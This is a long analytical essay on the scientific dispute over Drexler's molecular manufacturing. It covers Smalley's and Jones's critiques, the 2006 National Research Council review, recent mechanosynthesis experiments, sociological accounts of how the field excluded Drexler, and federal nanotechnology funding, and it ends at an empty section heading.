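The claim about water was wrong. The Foresight rebuttal cites 1984 work by A. Zaks and A. M. Klibanov, who found that enzymes can work in organic solvents, and adds that some enzymes act on vapors with no liquid present. But an enzyme that works in a solvent is very different from a tool that builds diamond, and Foresight went much too far when it called the scientific evidence against its program "a chemists' urban legend". The objection about the short list still held after the exchange, because in 2003 Drexler could cite calculations but hardly any reactions that anyone had carried out by mechanical positioning. That was a good reason to doubt him, but not enough to justify saying "never".

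### Jones's objections

The physicist Richard Jones made a different criticism that has lasted better. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he wrote that he did not think Drexler's approach fundamentally contradicted any physical law, but he thought it the least likely route to advanced nanotechnology because it applied engineering that works at large scales to a much smaller scale, where conditions are different.

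Jones illustrated this with the tiny submarine that magazines liked to show traveling through a blood vessel. At that size the liquid's viscosity matters far more than the submarine's momentum, so it could not coast. Water molecules would bombard it from all sides, causing Brownian motion, and its parts would constantly flex. Surface forces are also so strong at this scale that it would probably stick to the first thing it touched. Living cells make use of these conditions. Their molecules are soft, find each other through random jostling, and do work by changing shape. Drexler had assumed that engineers with stiffer materials could improve on cells, but Jones replied that billions of years of evolution had already adapted life to the physics of this scale. He therefore thought people should stop worrying about gray goo, since anyone who wanted to make it would have to design an organism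 better suited to the Earth than the existing ones.

In 2005 Jones turned his doubts into research questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines. He asked whether the parts would keep their shape, since some small diamond clusters become covered in a layer of graphite-like carbon. Drexler had calculated in *Nanosystems* that thermal motion would make the tip of a molecular arm wobble by less than the width of an atom, but Jones wanted simulations of a complicated machine whose mountings shook as well. Simulations of sliding surfaces had also given much higher friction than Drexler had estimated, and *Nanosystems* gave only an outline of its electric motor. A working factory would also have to take in raw materials while keeping out almost all water and oxygen molecules, and Jones knew of no adequate design for a valve that could do this.

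The sixth problem was how to get there from existing technology. Robert Freitas wanted to develop probe microscopes until they could build things mechanically. Drexler still preferred the route he proposed in 1981, which began with proteins and moved on to stiffer machines. Jones could not see how anyone would make that transition.

Supporters had partial answers. In *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one reply pointed out that probe microscopes routinely position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature, despite thermal noise. It also mentioned adamantane, a ten-carbon fragment of diamond with hydrogen on its surface, whose molecules stay intact even when it melts. So thermal motion and unstable surfaces do not rule out every design. But a microscope is a large instrument with one tip, while a molecular factory would need many tiny, shaking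 parts to work together. The Nanofactory Collaboration, founded by Freitas and Merkle, keeps its own long list of unsolved problems and has welcomed Jones's criticisms. Jones presented his objections only as open problems, and they remain open.

### What the 2006 review concluded

Congress had dropped the House's proposed study of molecular manufacturing and asked the National Research Council only about self-assembly. The council's committee held a workshop with experts in February 2005 and published its findings in *A Matter of Size* (2006). The question was easy to answer because manufacturers already used self-assembly to make materials such as semi-permeable membranes and to help make simple devices such as medical sensors.

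The committee then explained why self-assembly would not be enough for complicated products. Simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a serious mistake grows with the number of parts. If one join in a thousand goes wrong and a product needs 10,000 joins, the chance that every join is correct is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Living cells and factories deal with this by sorting and purifying parts at each stage and restricting how the parts can move.

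The committee then chose to consider a broader question that Congress had not asked, whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision. This was close to what the House had originally wanted to know. The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted scientific knowledge but concerned devices that nobody could yet build. It compared them with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rocket travel into space, and with then-current studies of elevators that would climb a cable into space. The first comparison is favorable to Drexler, since rockets reached space half a century later, but nobody has built a space elevator.

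The committee concluded that the speed, error rates and energy efficiency such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it could not identify the best line of research. These findings contradict Roco's statement that scientists agreed the machines could not exist. They also give little support to Foresight's claim that development would need hard work but no scientific breakthroughs.

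The committee described the kinds of experiments it wanted but did not name particular ones. It said researchers should identify the basic experimental steps on which the long-term goal depended, and carry out "proof-of-principle" studies of key components that would be useful in themselves. It thought funding should go to investigators who could produce demonstrations linked to the theoretical models. Foresight was pleased, and in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* it quoted the review's call for experiments to supply "ground truth".

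### Experiments since the review

By 2006 scientists could do some chemistry with the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope. For example, they could use the microscope's current to knock single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface, then let phosphorus atoms settle in the gaps. But Drexler's scheme needed a tool that makes or breaks a chosen bond by mechanical movement. The most direct recent evidence on such a tool comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle.

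A long-standing difficulty with these microscopes is that the operator rarely knows how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, got around this by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Their probe ends in a flat patch of silicon, where the building happens. Below it, tall three-legged molecules stand on a second piece of silicon, and each acts as a tip that images the patch. Each molecule has a pair of carbon atoms at the top, capped with an iodine atom. The operator raises the voltage to remove the iodine, which leaves a very reactive end, then sets the voltage to zero and moves the probe toward the molecule in small steps until a reaction occurs. The molecules pulled a single hydrogen atom off the patch in 27 of 28 trials.

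The next step was to add atoms. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They first used current to remove two hydrogen atoms from the silicon, then pressed the molecule against the gap. The carbon pair moved to the surface successfully in 184 of 197 attempts (93 percent). They also joined two pairs into a four-carbon chain and built two such chains side by side, though the last step of that sequence worked in only 27 of 32 attempts. Their largest pattern was an X of 18 carbon atoms. The carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero.

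Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same molecule on silicon without the protective hydrogen. It delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then strengthened the molecule's grip by shortening its legs and substituting carbon for the germanium atom that had held the carbon pair. The new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of 77 kelvin. They used it to cut an L shape by removing about ten atoms and, in another test, to correct a mistake by picking up a stray atom.

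These results largely resolve the sticky fingers problem as Smalley stated it. A mechanical tool can release its load in the right place without a liquid or extra fingers. But the results also support his view that chemistry is subtle. The same tool succeeded far more often on the prepared surface than on the bare one. As the tool pulled away from the prepared surface, either of two bonds could have broken, and their calculated strengths were within about 1 percent of each other. The one that broke was calculated to be very slightly stronger, though a fuller simulation of the whole movement did produce the observed result. Smalley's list of reliable reactions now has several entries but is still very short.

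The work is still nowhere near producing an assembler. Eighteen atoms is far fewer than the billion that Drexler allowed for a self-copying system. At a 93 percent success rate per step, without error correction, a 100-step structure would come out right about once in a thousand attempts. The method needs an ultra-high vacuum, extreme cold and a full-size microscope, and the researchers stop after each approach to take an image. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Jones had warned that thermal motion and surface forces would be most serious for devices in ordinary conditions, which the Ottawa experiments do not test. The results are also harder for others to check because Blue and colleagues treat the underlying data as the intellectual property of the company, which hopes to commercialize the method.

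Automation may make such work less laborious. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that can manipulate individual molecules to build materials. The system could speed up the work, but it would not replace the microscope with a molecular machine.

Researchers who took their methods from biology have gone further. Jones gives two examples in *The slow road to digital matter*, published on Soft Machines about two decades after his six challenges. Nadrian Seeman founded DNA nanotechnology, in which researchers choose the sequences of DNA strands so that the strands pair up and assemble themselves into a planned structure. This comes close to specifying matter digitally, though only for a narrow range of materials. Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on synthetic molecular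 machines, including motors. These achievements show that people can design structures and moving parts at the molecular scale, as Drexler expected in 1981. But neither uses a rigid arm to put reactive molecules in place or has led to the stiff, dry machines that were supposed to follow.

Jones also notes that in 2005 Ray Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology by about 2025. That date has passed, as have the 15 years that Drexler suggested to Senator Gore in 1992, so the scientists who thought the timetables absurd were right. The statistician Cosma Shalizi was an enthusiast around 1990 but had given up on the vision by 2004. In a July 2026 update to *Nanotechnology* (1995), he concluded that molecular technology had developed along much wetter and messier lines than Drexler imagined, but that Drexler's version "was not a crazy idea to pursue".

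### Whether doubt justified refusing a study

Scientists therefore had good reasons to criticize molecular manufacturing, and especially to tell frightened students that nobody was about to build a self-copying robot. It is harder to say whether those reasons also justified dropping the study of feasibility. A defender of that decision could argue that governments cannot investigate every unlikely idea, and that an official study would have given this one credibility it had not earned. Jones wrote on his blog that the field lacked money because very few scientists thought it had "the remotest chance of working", and so few had applied for grants. He thought its supporters should go back to the normal scientific process and argue their case there.

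This would be a strong defense if Drexler had proposed something like a perpetual motion machine, which scientists can reject without examining the design because it breaks a known law. Jones found no such violation, and neither did the 2006 committee. Jones said he would turn down a $50 million program to develop the technology but would award $2 million for preliminary studies of his six problems, and ask the researchers to come back in two years. The House had asked for less than that, since its study required a committee to assess the evidence but required no laboratory work.

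The critics had not already assessed Drexler's technical work themselves, either. Jones wrote in 2011 that its validity had "largely been left unexamined". This undercuts both Drexler's boast that *Nanosystems* had withstood a decade of scrutiny and the scientists who spoke as if they had refuted it. In his letters, Drexler twice asked Smalley to support an independent review, and Smalley did not respond to the suggestion either time.

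The study the House wanted might well have reached the same uncertain conclusion as *A Matter of Size*, perhaps with more detail about barriers and timing. That conclusion would still have been more accurate than "simply impossible", and it would have come from a body with no stake in either man's reputation. The scientific objections justified skepticism, a low priority for funding and blunt criticism of the forecasts, but not a refusal to have the question examined. There were probably reasons for that refusal besides the chemistry.

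## The case that the field was protecting its funding and standing

Drexler's allies said the field's leaders refused to examine his proposal because they feared losing funding. The Foresight Institute wrote that Smalley, whom it called the leading scientific spokesperson for the NNI, had tried to dismiss Joy's concerns because they threatened government funding. Drexler said in March 2004 that NNI policy opposed both research on molecular manufacturing and open discussion of it. Sociologists and historians who studied the episode agree that reputation mattered, but they describe the field's response as less deliberate.

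These accounts need different evidence. A campaign to silence Drexler would mean people worked together to deny his proposal a hearing, whatever they thought of its merits. Boundary work can happen without a plan or bad faith. A chemist who sincerely thinks an idea is wrong, and who keeps having to answer for it to reporters and members of Congress, has an incentive to reject it more firmly than the evidence allows. If enough chemists do so, their separate rejections can look like a campaign.

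### The charge of a campaign

The field had a lot of funding to protect. According to a 2003 article from Econlib, an economics website, the NNI received $422 million in 2001, and President Bush was asking for $847 million for fiscal 2004, at a time when most budgets outside homeland security were flat or shrinking.

In his Wired column *Stamping Out Good Science*, the law professor Lawrence Lessig (2004) warned that politics threatened the future of nanotechnology. Foresight Institute's *Lawrence Lessig on efforts to stamp out MNT research* describes the column as an account of efforts to keep molecular manufacturing from competing for NNI money. It also identifies Lessig as a Foresight adviser, so he was not a neutral witness. Still, he judged the scientists less harshly than Foresight did. "Science thus becomes irrational because we can't imagine government as rational," he wrote, apparently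 meaning that scientists denied a danger because they expected politicians to overreact to it.

The best evidence of a campaign to silence Drexler is the NanoBusiness Alliance's lobbying against the feasibility study. But the Alliance was a trade group, and nobody has shown that Smalley or Roco asked it to act. In March 2004 an unnamed source alleged that an NNI official had tried to get Drexler uninvited from a conference at the University of South Carolina. If the story is true, the official failed. If there was a campaign, it was not very effective, since Drexler got his exchange with Smalley onto the cover of a leading chemistry magazine and his allies made up half the panel at a congressional hearing.

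### How scientists borrowed the vision

Granqvist and Laurila give the fullest account of the less deliberate process. In spring 2006 they interviewed 16 people, including government officials, lobbyists, pioneering scientists and members of Drexler's camp, whom they call futurists. People often remember events as neater than they were, so the researchers used the interviews mainly to learn which events and people mattered. They then worked through four large sets of documents.

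| Source | Amount | Period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 16 (118 pages) | March–May 2006 | People may rationalize after the event |
| Foresight's newsletter | 52 issues (over 1,000 pages) | 1987–2005 | Drexler's allies chose what to report |
| News, editorials and letters in Science | 262 items (664 pages) | 1991–2005 | Nothing on the earliest years |
| Congressional hearings | 12 (1,583 pages) | 1992–2005 | Nothing on the earliest years |
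| Newspaper and business stories | 327 items (940 pages) | 1986–2005 | Coverage followed what interested the media |

They left out nine other hearings in which "nano" came up only in passing. For most years, they sampled the newspapers by taking the first article they found on or after the 1st and 15th of each month.

They divide the history into three phases. From 1986 to the early 1990s, Drexler's camp supplied most of what the public knew about nanotechnology. Many newspaper items from those years were reviews of science fiction novels, and the few scientists who had heard of nanotechnology thought it was science fiction. Government took an interest earlier than most scientists. Drexler was one of 15 invited participants in a workshop on miniaturization held by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

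Scientists liked the word "nanotechnology" because it suggested the next step after microtechnology. In October 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered money for nanotechnology, which it defined as manufacture and measurement at 0.1 to 100 nanometers. By March 1990 Foresight was complaining in its newsletter about this "broader, British meaning". These dates count against the idea that American officials invented the size-based definition to exclude Drexler. British officials were using a version of it 12 years before Clinton announced the NNI, when there was no public alarm about nanotechnology to escape.

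In the second phase, which lasted until 1999, scientists adopted the word and some of the excitement around it. A physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that "nanotechnology" became respectable around the mid-1990s, once people like Smalley and Steven Chu were using it. As he remembered it, scientists were content to let the enthusiasts hold their conferences, and decided "we'll start some journals". A lobbyist said the word was useful in Washington, where Congress was on course to double the budget of the National Institutes of Health over five years while money for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. The lobbyist described the NNI as a way of getting "the public in the Congress and elected officials excited" about the physical sciences again.

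The scientists' own promises also grew. In June 1999, Smalley told Congress, "We are about to enter a golden new era." Another physicist recalled "a lot of hyping way beyond Drexler" by researchers who wanted the funding initiative. His remark is somewhat more credible because he was describing his own colleagues. Cynthia Selin's *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) describes a similar sequence, in which speculative claims gave the field legitimacy and its promoters later shifted the meaning of "nanotechnology" toward the present so that they could start to deliver.

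In the third phase, from 2000 to 2005, scientists pushed the futurists out. Once the field had funding, talk of utopia and disaster became a liability, and Europe's rejection of genetically modified food had recently shown what a frightened public could do. Scientists who had ignored Drexler while borrowing from him now had to say publicly how they differed. This was awkward because most of them did not think of themselves as nanotechnologists and had trouble saying what the field was. One physicist said, "It's nice to have something so broad that failure is not an option."

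Granqvist and Laurila's main finding is that scientists who borrow a popular idea gain resources, because the public and politicians already find it exciting, but can't control what it means to other people. Boundary work usually succeeds because scientists decide who publishes in their journals and who gets a post in their departments. They couldn't control novelists, newspapers or environmental groups in this way, and these groups had learned what nanotechnology meant from Drexler and went on using his meaning. Scientists also kept blurring the distinction between their work and Drexler's vision. They still promised a revolution, and chemists used "self-replication" for processes that most readers could not have distinguished from runaway machines, though the two were unrelated.

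This explanation accounts for why the rejection came after the NNI's launch, when scientists had more to lose. It also accounts for why repeated denials did so little to separate the field from gray goo, and it doesn't require anyone to have lied.

The study covers only one field in one country, however, and Granqvist and Laurila call for comparisons with others. They sketch one with biotechnology, which they say grew up mainly among scientists, engineers and companies, and so had clearer boundaries. But biotechnology ran into severe public opposition anyway, which partly weakens their argument. Borrowing a vision may make such opposition worse, but it is evidently not the only cause. Some of the background figures are also uncertain. Granqvist and Laurila write that public funding rose tenfold in the United States between 2000 and 2005, whereas Reason's figure for 2000 and the request for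 2004 imply that it roughly tripled in four years.

### The duel in the magazines

People other than scientists also drew boundaries around nanotechnology. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) examined how the exchange between Drexler and Smalley in *Chemical and Engineering News* came to look like a scientific controversy between two men. Kaplan and Radin call such magazines "para-scientific" media, which depend on close ties to formal scientific publishing but also seek readers with other kinds of expertise.

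Drexler and Smalley each used the magazine to define the field in his own favor. Kaplan and Radin argue that people in the para-scientific media were also using the two men. The point-counterpoint format reduced a complicated set of uncertainties about nanotechnology to two irreconcilable views. The controversy attracted readers and, Kaplan and Radin argue, influenced policy and research.

In 2003, people disagreed about whether a mechanical tool could place a reactive molecule, whether a whole factory of such tools could run outside a vacuum, whether it could copy itself, how engineers might build it and how long that would take. A sensible chemist could have answered yes to the first question and had serious doubts about the rest. The debate between Drexler and Smalley left out views like those of Vicki Colvin, who would not call anything impossible, and Richard Jones, who thought Drexler's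 route was merely the least promising one. Both views have held up better than Smalley's claim that it was "simply impossible".

Some of the polarization therefore probably came from editors who wanted a lively feature, and had little to do with the NNI's budget. But the editors did not create the quarrel, and Drexler himself had wanted to have it in public. The exchange also appeared after Congress's final vote, so it cannot explain why Congress dropped the feasibility study. If magazines influenced that decision, the earlier attacks in Scientific American are a more likely cause.

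### Inevitable, revolutionary and familiar

Scientists who rejected Drexler's machines still talked about the future much as he did. In *Small, but Determined*, the historian Cyrus Mody (2004) found that both sides showed technological determinism, the belief that a technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to it. Drexler had written in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers seemed "almost inevitable", because each step toward them would pay for itself and cells, which Mody calls a proof three billion years old, already showed that molecular machines could work.

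The chemist George Whitesides was one of Drexler's firmest critics, but he made a similar argument. He wrote in 2001 that nanoscale machines already existed inside living cells, and that cells had transformed the planet's surface and atmosphere. He thought the open question was where engineers should look for designs. Drexler had also feared falling behind, and so argued that a trustworthy group should build assemblers first. Supporters of the NNI shared that fear, and one told a Senate committee in 2002 that "the worldwide race for preeminence in nanotechnology is on".

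Mody describes what happened to Drexler as a "ritual expulsion", in which both prominent and ordinary researchers took part so that their field could become mainstream. But he treats the scientific disagreement as genuine. In his account, critics doubted that engineers could copy cells in the way Drexler proposed, so they also doubted his machines and his picture of the future. Mody also found that many researchers were good-humored about the situation. They saw nanotechnology as "a bandwagon whose content they do not quite understand" and were making the best of it. Researchers with that attitude are unlikely to have joined a campaign, though they might well have gone along with an expulsion.

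In *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow looked at how enthusiasts' claims about nanotechnology changed with the occasion. When they wanted support, they called it revolutionary. A US government document predicted that it would matter at least as much as antibiotics, the integrated circuit and plastics combined. Smalley denied that Drexler's revolution was possible, but he promised one himself when he approvingly quoted a similar prediction by Roco in written testimony to Congress.

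When people became worried about nanotechnology, the field began presenting it as familiar. One engineer noted that car tires are black because they contain trillions of nanoscale carbon particles. A textbook traced the field to a fourth-century Roman glass cup, now in the British Museum, which contains tiny particles of silver and gold. These facts are true, but they offer little reassurance about new materials and fit badly with the field's promise to change the world.

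Sparrow found a similar tension in arguments about regulation. Enthusiasts called nanotechnology inevitable when someone proposed to restrict it, but precarious when they wanted money, helpful laws or a friendlier public. They usually tried to reconcile these claims by saying that somebody would develop it anyway, and that policy could only affect which country profited. Sparrow doubts this argument, because laws and public attitudes that stop a technology in one country can spread to others.

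His second pair of claims helps explain the expulsion. If leaders of the field had thought nanotechnology was inevitable, they could have ignored *Prey* and Prince Charles. They behaved as though they thought it was precarious, and fear of losing public money would have given them a reason to disown an embarrassing vision.

Still, the contradictions Sparrow identifies do not prove that anyone was dishonest. He says that most contributors used only one claim from each pair, so the conflict is often between different speakers. He also allows that careful versions of the claims might be compatible. A material, for example, can be old and still have new uses. Critics were selective too, stressing how revolutionary the technology was when they wanted people to be wary of it.

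A companion article, *Talkin' 'Bout a (Nanotechnological) Revolution* (Sparrow, 2008), imagines a revolutionary who goes on a talk show and makes the same promises as nanotechnology's enthusiasts. He says that his group will change everyone's life, some people may die along the way, nobody elected the group, and its victory is inevitable. Viewers would be outraged. Sparrow concludes that scientists should either tone down their talk of "revolution" or let the public decide whether it wants one. The NNI's leaders did neither. They kept promising a revolution and disowned only the version that frightened people.

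### How much reputation explains

Smalley's rejection of Drexler's vision is the hardest to explain by money alone. Drexler's idea had drawn him to the field, and his main objection apparently predates the public alarm. He already seems to have held it in 1997, when he gave a keynote talk at a Foresight conference, so he was still willing to appear with Drexler's allies at that point.

But his tone changed. By June 1999, when he asked Congress for a national program, he was calling Drexler's version a fantasy, and after Joy's essay he told a mass readership that the robots would "never" arrive. His interest in the program's reputation may explain why he became so emphatic, though not why he disagreed. The 1999 testimony also suggests that Foresight put too much weight on Joy's essay, since scientists seeking money for a serious program already had reason to keep their distance from Drexler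 before the public feared nanotechnology.

Some critics doubted Drexler's vision even though they had no nanotechnology money to protect. Garfinkel, who challenged the technical details in 1990, was a reporter for the Christian Science Monitor with a degree in chemistry. Congress would not fund a national program for another decade, and the magazine that printed his critique remarked that no one had publicly criticized the idea before. Greenpeace, which was not trying to help the industry, also set the catastrophic scenarios aside. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who lost his early enthusiasm, also seems to have had nothing to gain.

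Showing that someone had a motive does not refute their argument. Smalley was wrong about enzymes and water and right about the short list of reliable reactions, whatever he hoped to gain from either claim. The same applies to Drexler's side, which had its own interests. Foresight wanted research money and a role in policy. It was also losing the argument among scientists, and a story about suppression would have been a comfortable explanation.

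Motives are more relevant to the narrower question of why prominent scientists said "impossible" when the evidence supported only "unlikely", and why nobody in charge wanted an outside review. Smalley and Roco, who made the most sweeping denials, had both campaigned for the NNI. Jones and the National Research Council's committee had less at stake in the program's public image and reached more moderate conclusions. We would expect this pattern if concern for reputation had led the field to use stronger language, but it rests on a handful of people. Colvin doesn't fit the pattern, since her center depended on federal money and she still refused to say "impossible".

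Concern for their reputations probably had a modest effect on what scientists believed and a larger one on how they expressed it and whom they were willing to be seen with. This supports the sociologists' account. Foresight's stronger account is well supported only in the case of the deleted study, where a trade group openly said what it had asked for.

### What the archives could show

Granqvist and Laurila mostly studied public statements. A historian would need to know what the same people said to one another in private to judge how much reputation mattered.

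The most useful papers would be the drafts of the nanotechnology bill from the fall of 2003 and the notes of the staff who negotiated it. They might show who replaced "molecular manufacturing" with "molecular self-assembly" and what reason that person gave. It would support the scientists' account if the reason was that the chemistry was hopeless, and Foresight's if it was concern about headlines or appropriations. The planning files for the NNI's workshop that December could show whether the organizers removed futurists from the guest list or never thought of inviting them.

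A historian could count the proposals in the grant records and read the reviewers' comments to test the claim that officials kept molecular manufacturing from getting NNI money. Jones believed that few scientists had applied, in which case officials would have had little to suppress. If it turned out that reviewers had praised several proposals that program managers then rejected, the case for a campaign would be much stronger.

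Private letters from Smalley, Roco and their colleagues, especially from before and after April 2000, would help most in judging whether they were sincere. If Smalley was as certain in private as he was in print, he was probably saying what he thought. If he admitted doubts to friends that he kept from reporters, concern for the field's standing would be a much better explanation for his public statements. Editors' correspondence at Scientific American and Chemical and Engineering News could show who proposed the two-sided format and whether anyone suggested a third contributor.

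Even complete files might not contain an admission, since people rarely write down that they are protecting their reputations and often don't realize they are doing so. A historian would probably learn more from how their private writing changed as the publicity grew.

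## What the exclusion did to research

Drexler's allies believe that the field's rejection of molecular manufacturing prevented valuable research. Testing that belief requires working out whether anyone would have funded the research if the field's leaders had been friendlier to it. Showing that the subject got little money is easier but not enough, since most speculative ideas get little money.

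### Where the money went

The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* puts NNI spending at $464 million in fiscal 2001, the initiative's first year, slightly more than the $422 million in early accounts. Spending reached $1.9 billion in 2010, fell to about $1.5 billion by 2015, and later rose above its 2010 peak. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) gives $2.25 billion for 2024 and an estimated $2.12 billion for 2025. The president requested $1.45 billion for 2026, about a third less. Including that request, the total since 2001 is nearly $47 billion.

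Each agency in the NNI sets its own nanotechnology budget, and officials add the budgets up afterward. An NNI leader who disliked Drexler's ideas could discourage other agencies from supporting them, but could not withhold central funding, because the NNI has never had a common fund.

The Congressional Research Service breaks down the spending from 2006 to 2012 by type of work. The figures below are in millions of dollars and exclude about $511 million in one-time stimulus money from 2009.

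| Type of work | 2006 | 2012 | Total, 2006–2012 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic phenomena and processes | 456 | 519 | 3,471 | 30% |
| Devices and systems | 320 | 458 | 2,927 | 25% |
| Materials | 265 | 359 | 2,206 | 19% |
| Large facilities and equipment | 152 | 197 | 1,252 | 11% |
| Manufacturing | 34 | 115 | 496 | 4% |
| Measurement and standards | 51 | 58 | 484 | 4% |
| Safety, education and social questions | 74 | 152 | 812 | 7% |

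Manufacturing more than tripled but remained a small part of the program, and very little of it resembled Drexler's proposal. A later NNI manufacturing effort, for example, concentrated on carbon materials, materials with unusual optical properties, and nanoscale cellulose from plants. The funding categories have since changed. In 2024, basic research received 47 percent of the money, and applications, devices and systems received 38 percent. The National Institutes of Health alone spent a third of the total, on biomedical work.

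Molecular manufacturing has never had its own funding category. *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution*, an editorial in the spring 2005 issue of The New Atlantis, complained that Congress had clearly wanted some of the money to go to molecular manufacturing, but that virtually all of it had gone to "far more mundane nanoscale research". The editorial was right about the spending, but it offered little evidence of what Congress had wanted. It quoted two legislators who had talked about building things "atom by atom", a phrase that was also in the title of the government's brochure, so they may have been repeating the NNI's publicity.

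The clearest federal support came later, from the Department of Energy, under the name "atomically precise manufacturing". The department's undated fact sheet, *Atomically Precise Manufacturing (APM)*, reports $18.2 million in grants to universities and small businesses, which is about 0.04 percent of the NNI's cumulative total. That figure overstates the support for Drexler's method, because the grants also covered structures that assemble themselves from DNA, but it omits whatever other agencies spent on similar work without using the name.

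### Lock-in and lock-out

Arie Rip and Marloes van Amerom, science policy researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, explain how a subject can fall off the agenda without anyone deciding to ban it. Their chapter in Kaiser, Kurath and colleagues' *Governing Future Technologies* (2010) compares research policy to a landscape. Each funding program, definition and alliance wears a path, and the next researcher finds it easier to follow an existing path than to start a new one. Lock-in happens when a path becomes too hard to leave, and lock-out when an idea loses the people whom others accept as entitled to speak for it.

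They trace three discussions that began separately. Scientists argued about whether assemblers could work, officials and lobbyists argued about money, and the public and its advocates argued about risk. Between 2000 and 2004, the three began to influence one another. Scientists who called assemblers fiction gave officials a convenient reply to fears about gray goo, and those fears gave people seeking funds another reason to distance themselves from Drexler. Once Congress had secured the budget, the field no longer needed a visionary to promote it. Drexler understood what had happened in the same way.

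After that, even Drexler's attempts to rejoin the field counted against him. In 2004, he and Phoenix published a paper on doing without self-copying machines, hoping to move the discussion to more immediate dangers, such as military use. Promoters of mainstream nanotechnology presented the paper as a confession that gray goo had always been a fantasy, and journalists repeated this. Rip and van Amerom write "DREXLER" when they mean the figure people argued about, because by then that figure had little to do with the man. They conclude that molecular manufacturing in Drexler's sense is "a path not taken".

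This account explains well why the exclusion lasted, but it is weaker on the harm it did to research. It draws partly on blogs, newsletters and first-hand experience among nanotechnologists, and it does not count rejected proposals or abandoned projects. The exclusion of a bad idea would also look much the same from outside. The account does not predict a complete lock-out. It was written when new British grants had just appeared, and it suggests that molecular manufacturing might revive "under other labels", at least as a laboratory curiosity.

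### Drexler's claim about careers

In June 2004, Drexler said in Physics Today's *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology's Promise and Its Potential Problems* that the field was raising a generation of researchers "who have been told that molecular manufacturing will threaten ..." He did not say who had told them, and the article names no student who had been warned this way.

Some evidence suggests that the subject was socially awkward. In the same article, Stan Williams of Hewlett-Packard said of gray goo that "no one with half a brain takes that seriously". He was talking about runaway machines, not the chemistry, but a graduate student reading the magazine might not have felt safe relying on the difference. At a conference in December 2006, Richard Jones referred to Drexler as "the name that can't be spoken in polite society". Rip and van Amerom allow that he may have been half joking, but the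 joke depends on the audience recognizing the taboo.

In 2007 a Swiss federal materials laboratory published a booklet for the public that listed Drexler among the fathers of nanotechnology, alongside the inventors of the scanning tunneling microscope. Scientists at the laboratory told Rip and van Amerom that the text was the communications department's responsibility, not their own.

Drexler's claim is plausible but unproven. These stories show embarrassment, but nobody in them lost a job, a grant or a promotion. Senior scientists could also associate with Drexler's camp without obvious harm. Foresight Institute's *New Funding Opportunity from U.S. DOE* notes that Fraser Stoddart, a chemist at the University of California, Los Angeles, won Foresight's Feynman Prize in 2007 and shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry nine years later. But Stoddart was already eminent, so we can learn little from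 his case about the risk to someone without a permanent post.

### Three explanations for the gap

Stigma is the explanation Drexler's allies prefer. If it were the main cause, funders should have supported similar work once its supporters changed the vocabulary, or once a sympathetic official controlled a budget. A second possibility is that scientists judged the idea implausible, in which case reviewers should have rejected it under any name, at least where they recognized it. A third is that researchers had no first experiment to run, in which case funders should have paid for tools and components as these became feasible, but not for designs of complete factories.

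The National Research Council's 2006 review best supports the third explanation. Its committee thought that the structures Drexler described might be easy to build, but only with tools that did not yet exist. Researchers could model those tools on a computer, but showing that a structure would be stable did not show how to make it. The committee concluded that Drexler's arguments "do not yet constitute a research strategy or a research plan". It also reported that most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it was too early to predict what such systems could eventually do, a much milder opinion than Smalley's.

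Jones's observation that few researchers had applied for grants does not help to choose among the three explanations. A scientist might not apply because she fears ridicule, thinks the idea is hopeless, or does not know how to start. Events after 2006 are more informative.

### The 2007 roadmap

Foresight Nanotech Institute responded to the lack of a research plan a year later with *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), produced with Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organization that helps run several of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Three of those laboratories, Oak Ridge, Brookhaven and Pacific Northwest, hosted working meetings. Drexler and Peterson sat on the steering committee with Stoddart, the DNA nanotechnologist Nadrian Seeman, and prominent chemists from Harvard and Berkeley. Jones took part but is not credited with contributing material.

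Three years after the supposed expulsion was complete, Drexler could still gather respected scientists inside government laboratories, so it seems unlikely that the stigma was strong enough to stop all contact. But private sources, chiefly the Waitt Family Foundation and Sun Microsystems, funded the project, and the vocabulary had changed. The executive summary refers to "atomically precise manufacturing" and "productive nanosystems", and recommends work on cancer drugs, solar cells and sensors.

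The recommendations also show how early the work still was. Battelle and Foresight asked for stable, reproducible microscope tips, tips that could pick up and release molecules in known positions, and ways to inspect and repair mistakes. Supporters of molecular manufacturing were asking for much the same first steps as the National Research Council. They added that government and charities would have to pay for the long-term research, because industry could seldom afford to.

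### Programs in Britain and the United States

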